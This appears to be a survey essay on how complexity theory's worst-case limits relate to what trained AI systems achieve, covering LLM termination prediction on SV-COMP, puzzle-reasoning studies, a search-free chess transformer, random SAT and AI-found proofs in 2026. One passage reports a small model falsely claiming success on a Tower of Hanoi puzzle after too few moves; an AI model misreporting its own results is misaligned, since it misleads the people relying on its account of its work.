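Mohsin and colleagues point out that users ask models whether a loop will terminate. Many such questions are easy. A loop that subtracts 1 from a positive whole number and stops at 0 always terminates, and a program can prove this without running the loop. An agent that can't find a proof may not need one. It can run the code with a time limit, such as one minute. Whether the code finishes within that limit is decidable, and is often what matters for the agent's next action.

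## Where do worst-case results stop predicting what trained systems do?

No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stop. Yet in one large test, two language models outscored all but the best of the specialised tools. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 2,328 C programs from SV-COMP 2025, an international competition for software that checks other software. The models had to say whether each program stops on every possible input. This is a Π₂ question ("for every input, is there a step at which the program stops?"), so in general it is even harder than the halting problem.

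### Predicting whether real programs stop

The competition's scoring discourages guessing. A correct answer of "terminates" earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 32. A correct answer of "can run forever" earns 1 point if it comes with a proof that a checking program accepts, and nothing otherwise, while a wrong one loses 16. "Unknown" scores 0. Answering "terminates" therefore has a higher expected score than "unknown" only if the chance of being right is above 32/34, or about 94%.

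Sultan and colleagues also scored each model by a vote. They sampled ten answers to each question, used the verdict if all ten agreed, and otherwise recorded "unknown".

| System | One answer | Vote of ten |
|---|---|---|
| PROTON (specialised tool) | 3,685 | – |
| UAutomizer (specialised tool) | 3,334 | – |
| AProVE (specialised tool) | 2,219 | – |
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 |
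| CWM, Meta's open model for code | 1,491 | 3,129 |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 |
| GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering | −5,145 | 546 |

The highest possible score was 4,079. Voting helped the weaker models most, because it turned many expensive mistakes into "unknown".

The models were much worse at proving their answers. For example, a loop that adds 2 to *x* as long as *x* is even will never stop if *x* starts out even. To prove this, a model had to describe the program as a graph with a cycle that the program can follow forever. The checker accepted only 41% of the graphs that GPT-5 supplied with correct verdicts. Results were better on 40 short programs, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced a valid graph in 80% of its attempts and stated exactly which inputs make the program run forever in 87%.

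Sultan and colleagues used only one checker, whereas the competition accepts a proof if any of several checkers accepts it, so the models' scores may be slightly too low. The models also ran on different computing resources from the tools, which had at most 15 minutes per program on ordinary processors. GPT-5 almost never failed on simple loops, but it failed on 15% of one group of multi-threaded programs, which run several sequences of instructions at once.

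Studies from 2024 and 2025 found that language models did worse than classical solvers on SAT and planning, which are decidable. Sultan and colleagues cite these studies but didn't repeat them with newer models. They suggest that SV-COMP's programs resemble everyday software more than the artificial instances in SAT and planning contests do, and that undecidable problems may suit language models better because solving them depends on heuristics instead of exhaustive search. The second explanation is less convincing, since good SAT solvers depend on heuristics too. The models may have done worse on SAT simply because programmers have been improving SAT solvers for decades. In any case, the ranking of these problems by theoretical difficulty doesn't predict how well a model does against the best available tool.

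### Failing at an easy puzzle

Language models have also failed at problems that complexity theory considers easy. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested models on four puzzles whose size they could increase gradually. The puzzles were swapping two sets of checkers, getting people across a river, rearranging stacks of blocks and solving the Tower of Hanoi, which takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves with *n* discs. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, which could write up to 64,000 tokens and had 25 attempts at each size.

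On small puzzles, models without a reasoning phase matched or beat reasoning models. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on large ones. Just below the size at which they failed, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues took this as evidence of a basic limit on how far such reasoning can scale.

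*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that Lawsen credits largely to the model Claude Opus, blames the design of the tests. One objection is clearly right. The river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs of people with a boat that holds three, but Shojaee and colleagues tested such cases and counted every answer as a failure. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also criticises them for including unsolvable puzzles.

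Lawsen's objection that the answers were too long to write out is weaker. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for the 12-disc solution but not the 13-disc one. Most models failed before reaching nine discs, where the solution takes only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that models cut their answers short before reaching the limit, citing one that wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the 15-disc solution, they nearly always succeeded, but there were too few trials to estimate the success rate reliably. The program is also a standard textbook exercise, so a model could write it from memory.

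Some failures are plain mistakes. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a small model, Qwen3-4B, attempting the Tower of Hanoi with seven discs. It made correct moves up to the 22nd, then put disc 5 on top of the smaller disc 3. It reported success after 63 moves, though the puzzle needs at least 127.

A steady rate of such mistakes would be enough to cause a collapse. A model that gets each move right with probability 99%, independently of the others, would solve the puzzle 73% of the time with five discs, 28% with seven, and 0.6% with nine. Making a tenth as many mistakes would delay the collapse by only three or four discs, because each extra disc doubles the number of moves. This calculation doesn't explain why the reasoning became shorter, but it shows that a sudden drop in the score needn't mean a sudden loss of ability.

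None of this follows from the theorems about hard problems. The Tower of Hanoi has a long solution, but a simple rule gives every move, so the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, as Lawsen points out. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so their error rates are weak evidence about newer ones. A newer model also doesn't have to write out every move. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, wrote its planning heuristics as code for a search program to run.

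### One board instead of every board

Hardness theorems describe how the required computation grows as instances get larger, while a trained system may face only one size. In chess, for example, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that deciding who can win from a given position is EXP-complete when the board may have any size. So no polynomial-time program can play perfectly on every board.

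In 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to play ordinary chess without searching ahead. They took positions from ten million games and had Stockfish, a leading chess program, estimate how good each legal move was. The transformer learned to predict these estimates and played the move with the highest prediction. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Stockfish had done the searching in advance, so here too training reduced the work needed to choose each move.

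The theorem doesn't apply to this system, since an eight-by-eight board has a fixed number of positions. In principle, a table could list the best move in each one. But chess has more than 10⁴⁰ legal positions, so nobody could build the table, and the fixed size alone can't explain why a network with 270 million parameters plays well. Good moves must also follow patterns that the network can store in much less space than the table would need. Strong play against people also doesn't require perfect play.

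Termination is likewise decidable in principle for programs with a fixed amount of memory, though an exhaustive check would usually take far too long.

### Typical instances and hard ones

NP-hardness concerns only the worst case, but a trained system meets instances from some distribution. Average-case complexity studies how hard problems are under such distributions. It can't judge whether an algorithm is fast by its average number of steps alone, because the verdict can depend on the machine. Suppose an algorithm takes *n*² steps on nearly all *n*-bit inputs and 2ⁿ steps on just one of the 2ⁿ possible inputs. If all inputs are equally likely, it takes about *n*² + 1 steps on average. On a simpler machine that squares the number of steps, the one bad input takes 4ⁿ steps and adds 2ⁿ to the average, which makes the algorithm slow.

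Leonid Levin removed this problem in the 1980s. His definition requires that, for some ε above zero, the average of T^ε grows at most linearly in *n*, where T is the running time. In the example, ε = ¼ works on both machines, because the bad input contributes at most 2^(*n*/2) × 2⁻ⁿ, which is tiny.

Nobody has proved that NP contains any problem that is hard on average, even assuming that P differs from NP. Russell Impagliazzo used the name "Heuristica" for a possible world where NP-complete problems are hard in the worst case but easy on nearly all instances that anyone can generate efficiently. In that world, a heuristic could succeed on nearly all of those instances without contradicting any NP-hardness result.

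Random SAT formulas show how much the distribution matters. Suppose each clause contains three different variables out of *n*, chosen at random, and each variable is negated with probability ½. A given assignment makes each clause true with probability 7/8, so a formula with *m* clauses has on average 2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ satisfying assignments. For 100 variables, this gives:

| Clauses | Clauses per variable | Average number of satisfying assignments |
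|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 | 5 × 10¹² |
| 427 | 4.27 | 220,000 |
| 600 | 6 | 0.00002 |

Nearly every large random 3-SAT formula is satisfiable at three clauses per variable and unsatisfiable at six. Physicists call this kind of abrupt change a *phase transition*. It happens at about 4.27 clauses per variable, where roughly half the formulas are satisfiable. The average number of satisfying assignments is still large there because a few formulas have enormous numbers of them, while many have none.

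Standard solvers take longest near this ratio. With few clauses, they quickly find one of the many solutions, and with many clauses, each guess soon leads to a contradiction. Near 4.27, a solver may set many variables before a wrong early guess produces a contradiction. Problems well above 4.27 are only relatively easy. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that at any fixed ratio above the transition, proofs of unsatisfiability in the logic that most solvers use almost always grow exponentially with the number of variables.

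A model's score on "SAT" therefore depends on the ratio of clauses to variables that the testers choose. Hazra and colleagues (2025), cited by Sultan and colleagues, used this phase transition to test language models. Reasoning models did better than earlier models but worse than classical solvers.

### What is the right answer?

A hardness theorem applies to a problem with exactly specified inputs and correct outputs. Trained systems often have no such specification, and even a test may define the task inconsistently. In the block-stacking puzzle, Shojaee and colleagues told the models to find the *shortest* sequence of moves, but their checker accepted any sequence that reached the goal. Lawsen points out that finding the shortest sequence is NP-hard, while an algorithm can find a nearly shortest one in time proportional to the number of blocks. Whether the models faced an NP-hard problem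 therefore depends on whether we judge by the instructions or the checker. The marking also gave no credit for answering "impossible" to the unsolvable river puzzles, although that was the correct answer.

The difficulty is greater for a general assistant, whose users ask for summaries, advice and code without defining a perfect answer. Guerzhoy makes a similar point about the 2024 claim that learning human-like behaviour is intractable, since proving it by reduction from another problem requires a mathematical definition of "human-like".

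Redefining the task as whatever the model computes, as van Rooij and colleagues suggest for psychological theories, would not help anyone who wants to know whether the summaries are accurate. If a designer specifies an exact task, such as finding the shortest plan, the theorems apply again. The model may still fail on some inputs, which most users accept if it happens rarely enough.

### Where the limits still apply

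Suppose a company promises that its software will never approve a program that can run forever. It can keep this promise by approving a program only when the model supplies a proof that the program always stops and a reliable checker accepts the proof. By the argument about "don't know" answers, the software must then turn away infinitely many programs that do stop. A 99% success rate isn't enough to keep the promise, and neither is a vote among ten answers from the same model, because the answers may share a mistake.

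A high success rate also offers little protection if an opponent chooses the instances. The opponent can pose a hard termination problem without knowing anything about the model. For example, a program of a few lines can check 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop at the first even number that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, open since 1742, is that no such number exists, so anyone who could tell whether the program stops would settle it.

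Reductions give an opponent a more general way to construct hard tasks. The proof that a planning problem is NP-hard includes a procedure for turning any SAT formula into a planning task, so an opponent can start with a hard formula and give the agent the resulting task. Sultan and colleagues note that SV-COMP was not designed to be adversarial in this way, and they leave tests with adversarially rewritten programs to later work.

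Cryptography relies on problems that are hard for typical instances of a known size. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. Trying them all at 10¹⁸ a second would take about 11 trillion years, and almost every key is equally hard to find. The key must also be exact, since one with 127 correct bits won't decrypt a file. A trained system has no advantage here unless it finds a better method of attack. Such a method may exist, because the security of these ciphers rests on an unproven assumption stronger than P ≠ NP. An agent that only needs to read the file may also find a copy of the key in an unprotected folder, and theorems about ciphers don't rule that out.

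### Is finding proofs inherently difficult?

Many of the problems mathematicians work on have resisted experts for decades, even though they weren't chosen to defeat an AI system. Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, argue that AI won't make finding proofs substantially easier. They treat finding proofs as the problem of deciding whether a given statement follows from the standard axioms of mathematics. This problem is undecidable, because an algorithm for it would also solve the halting problem.

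Restricting the subject may not help much. An algorithm can decide every statement about whole numbers that uses addition but not multiplication. But Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that, for some constant *c*, every such algorithm needs more than 2^(2^(*cn*)) steps on some statements of length *n*, once *n* is large enough. If *c* were 0.1, a statement of 100 symbols could take more than 10³⁰⁸ steps. Rabin thought this would happen "very often, perhaps even almost always" for fairly short statements, but the theorem covers only the worst case.

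Dean and Naibo then look at three successes of automated mathematics:

- In 1996, a program called EQP found a 13-line proof that settled the Robbins problem, a question about the axioms of logic that had been open since the 1930s. The successful run took eight days.
- In 2016, a SAT solver showed that we can colour the numbers from 1 to 7,824 red or blue so that no three with *a*² + *b*² = *c*² all have the same colour, but that this is impossible for the numbers up to 7,825. The proof takes up more than 200 terabytes.
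- FunSearch, a system built around a language model, found 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line. The previous record was 496. The model proposed programs for constructing such sets, and the system tested them and kept the best, over about 2.5 million rounds.

Dean and Naibo say that all three used *brute force*, meaning that they generated candidates and tested them with a general method. They also classify the results as Σ₁ statements, which a single finite object, such as a set of 512 points, can establish. Famous open problems are mostly more complex. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is a Π₁ statement, which a search can refute by finding a counterexample but cannot prove by checking individual numbers. Dean and Naibo list it with other high-profile problems, including the Hodge conjecture and the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. They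 thought that solving such a problem by automated methods "may still be a long way off".

According to *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026, and in September OpenAI announced a 166-page proof about a version of the Navier–Stokes problem. On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds more manuscripts. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) writes that the past month's claims cover work on four of the Millennium Prize Problems, including the Hodge conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis. He believes many of the results are correct, but says their importance depends first on whether the proofs hold up.

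### What would count as evidence?

The unit distance result is safer evidence than the autumn announcements. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) reports that outside mathematicians, including Noga Alon and Tim Gowers, checked and simplified the proof. A formal proof can provide similar assurance. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro and a system called Aristotle produced one in the language Lean for problem 728, a smaller question of Erdős's.

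The unit distance conjecture concerns the largest number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among *n* points in the plane, and how fast this number grows with *n*. No single arrangement of points can refute a claim about growth, so a disproof has to supply arrangements for larger and larger *n*. The result, as mathematicians normally state it, is therefore not a Σ₁ statement. The disproof also doesn't look like brute force. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), mathematicians say they expect similar successes in which AI reveals unexpected connections and pushes existing techniques to their limit. Dean and Naibo regard borrowing ideas from apparently unrelated fields as typical of proofs that are not brute force.

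Dean and Naibo could reply, as they note themselves, that "this statement has a proof from these axioms" is always Σ₁, because a proof is a finite object that a program can check. But then every proved theorem fits their description, and no AI achievement could count against it. The term "brute force" can become too broad in the same way. FunSearch tried 2.5 million programs when there were more than 10¹⁹⁷⁵ possible sets of points, and Klainerman reports that as many as 10,000 AI agents worked on the Navier–Stokes proof. If any large search that tests its candidates counts as brute force, so does nearly all heuristic search, however good the heuristic.

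These results do not contradict the undecidability theorem. Klainerman points out that AI can make the search for proofs more effective, but no procedure is guaranteed to settle every question. However, Dean and Naibo's conclusion is about mathematical practice, so it also assumes that the problems mathematicians care about are roughly as hard as arbitrary statements. They recognise that these problems might be easier and call for a theory of "natural case complexity" that would give more weight to statements people are likely to ask about. So far, the results of 2026 suggest that at least some famous problems are much easier than the general theory would lead one to expect.

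A list of successes can't show how common such problems are. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) found 717 records of named open problems in papers that made substantial use of AI. It classed 103 as still open and 93 as partly solved. Researchers often don't publish failed attempts with AI, so these figures probably overstate AI's success. Better evidence would come from choosing the problems in advance and recording every failure and the computing time spent.

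Even a long run of correct proofs might not persuade everyone. Dean and Naibo call finding proofs a central goal of mathematics, but Klainerman thinks the main purpose is to discover important truths and understand how they are connected. He contrasts Abel, who proved that no general formula of the usual kind solves fifth-degree equations, with Galois, whose theory explained why. By this standard, an AI system that settled every famous conjecture without introducing new concepts would still have left out the most important part of mathematics. This objection is about the purpose of mathematics and doesn't depend on how hard proofs are to find.

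*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* suggests measuring the difficulty of finding a proof by the length, in bits, of the shortest hint that would let experts reconstruct it. Someone with no idea which hint is right could try every 20-bit hint in about a million attempts, but trying every 50-bit hint would take about 10¹⁵. A trained system that needs far fewer attempts must have learned which hints are likely to work. Researchers could compare the system's attempts with those of a blind search on theorems that need longer and longer hints, to see whether this advantage keeps growing or runs out.
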